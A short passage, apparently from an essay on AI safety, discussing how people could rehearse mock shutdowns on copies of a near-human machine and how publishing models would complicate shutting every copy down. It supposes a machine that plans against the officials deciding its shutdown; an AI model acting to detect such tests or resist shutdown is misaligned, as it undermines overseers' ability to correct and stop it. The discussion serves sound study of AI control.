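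People may still have a weaker form of this advantage over a near-human machine, because they can try out mock shutdowns on copies of it, provided the copies can't tell the shutdowns aren't real. The machine can't rehearse against copies of the officials who will decide whether to shut it down, although it may have learned a lot about officials in general from human writing.

Ismail also recommends making research on superhuman AI widely accessible. If that meant publishing the models themselves, many more people could look for signs of what a machine was planning. They could also run their own copies of it, and a shutdown would have to reach every copy.
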